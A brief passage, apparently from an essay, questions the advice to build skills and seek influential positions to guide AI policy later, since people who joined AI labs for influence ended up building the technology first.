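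The same author advised everyone else to build their skills and seek influential positions, so that they could guide policy once its direction became clearer. This keeps options open, but people who joined AI labs to gain influence were following much the same advice, and many of them were building the technology long before anyone had worked out how to use that influence.
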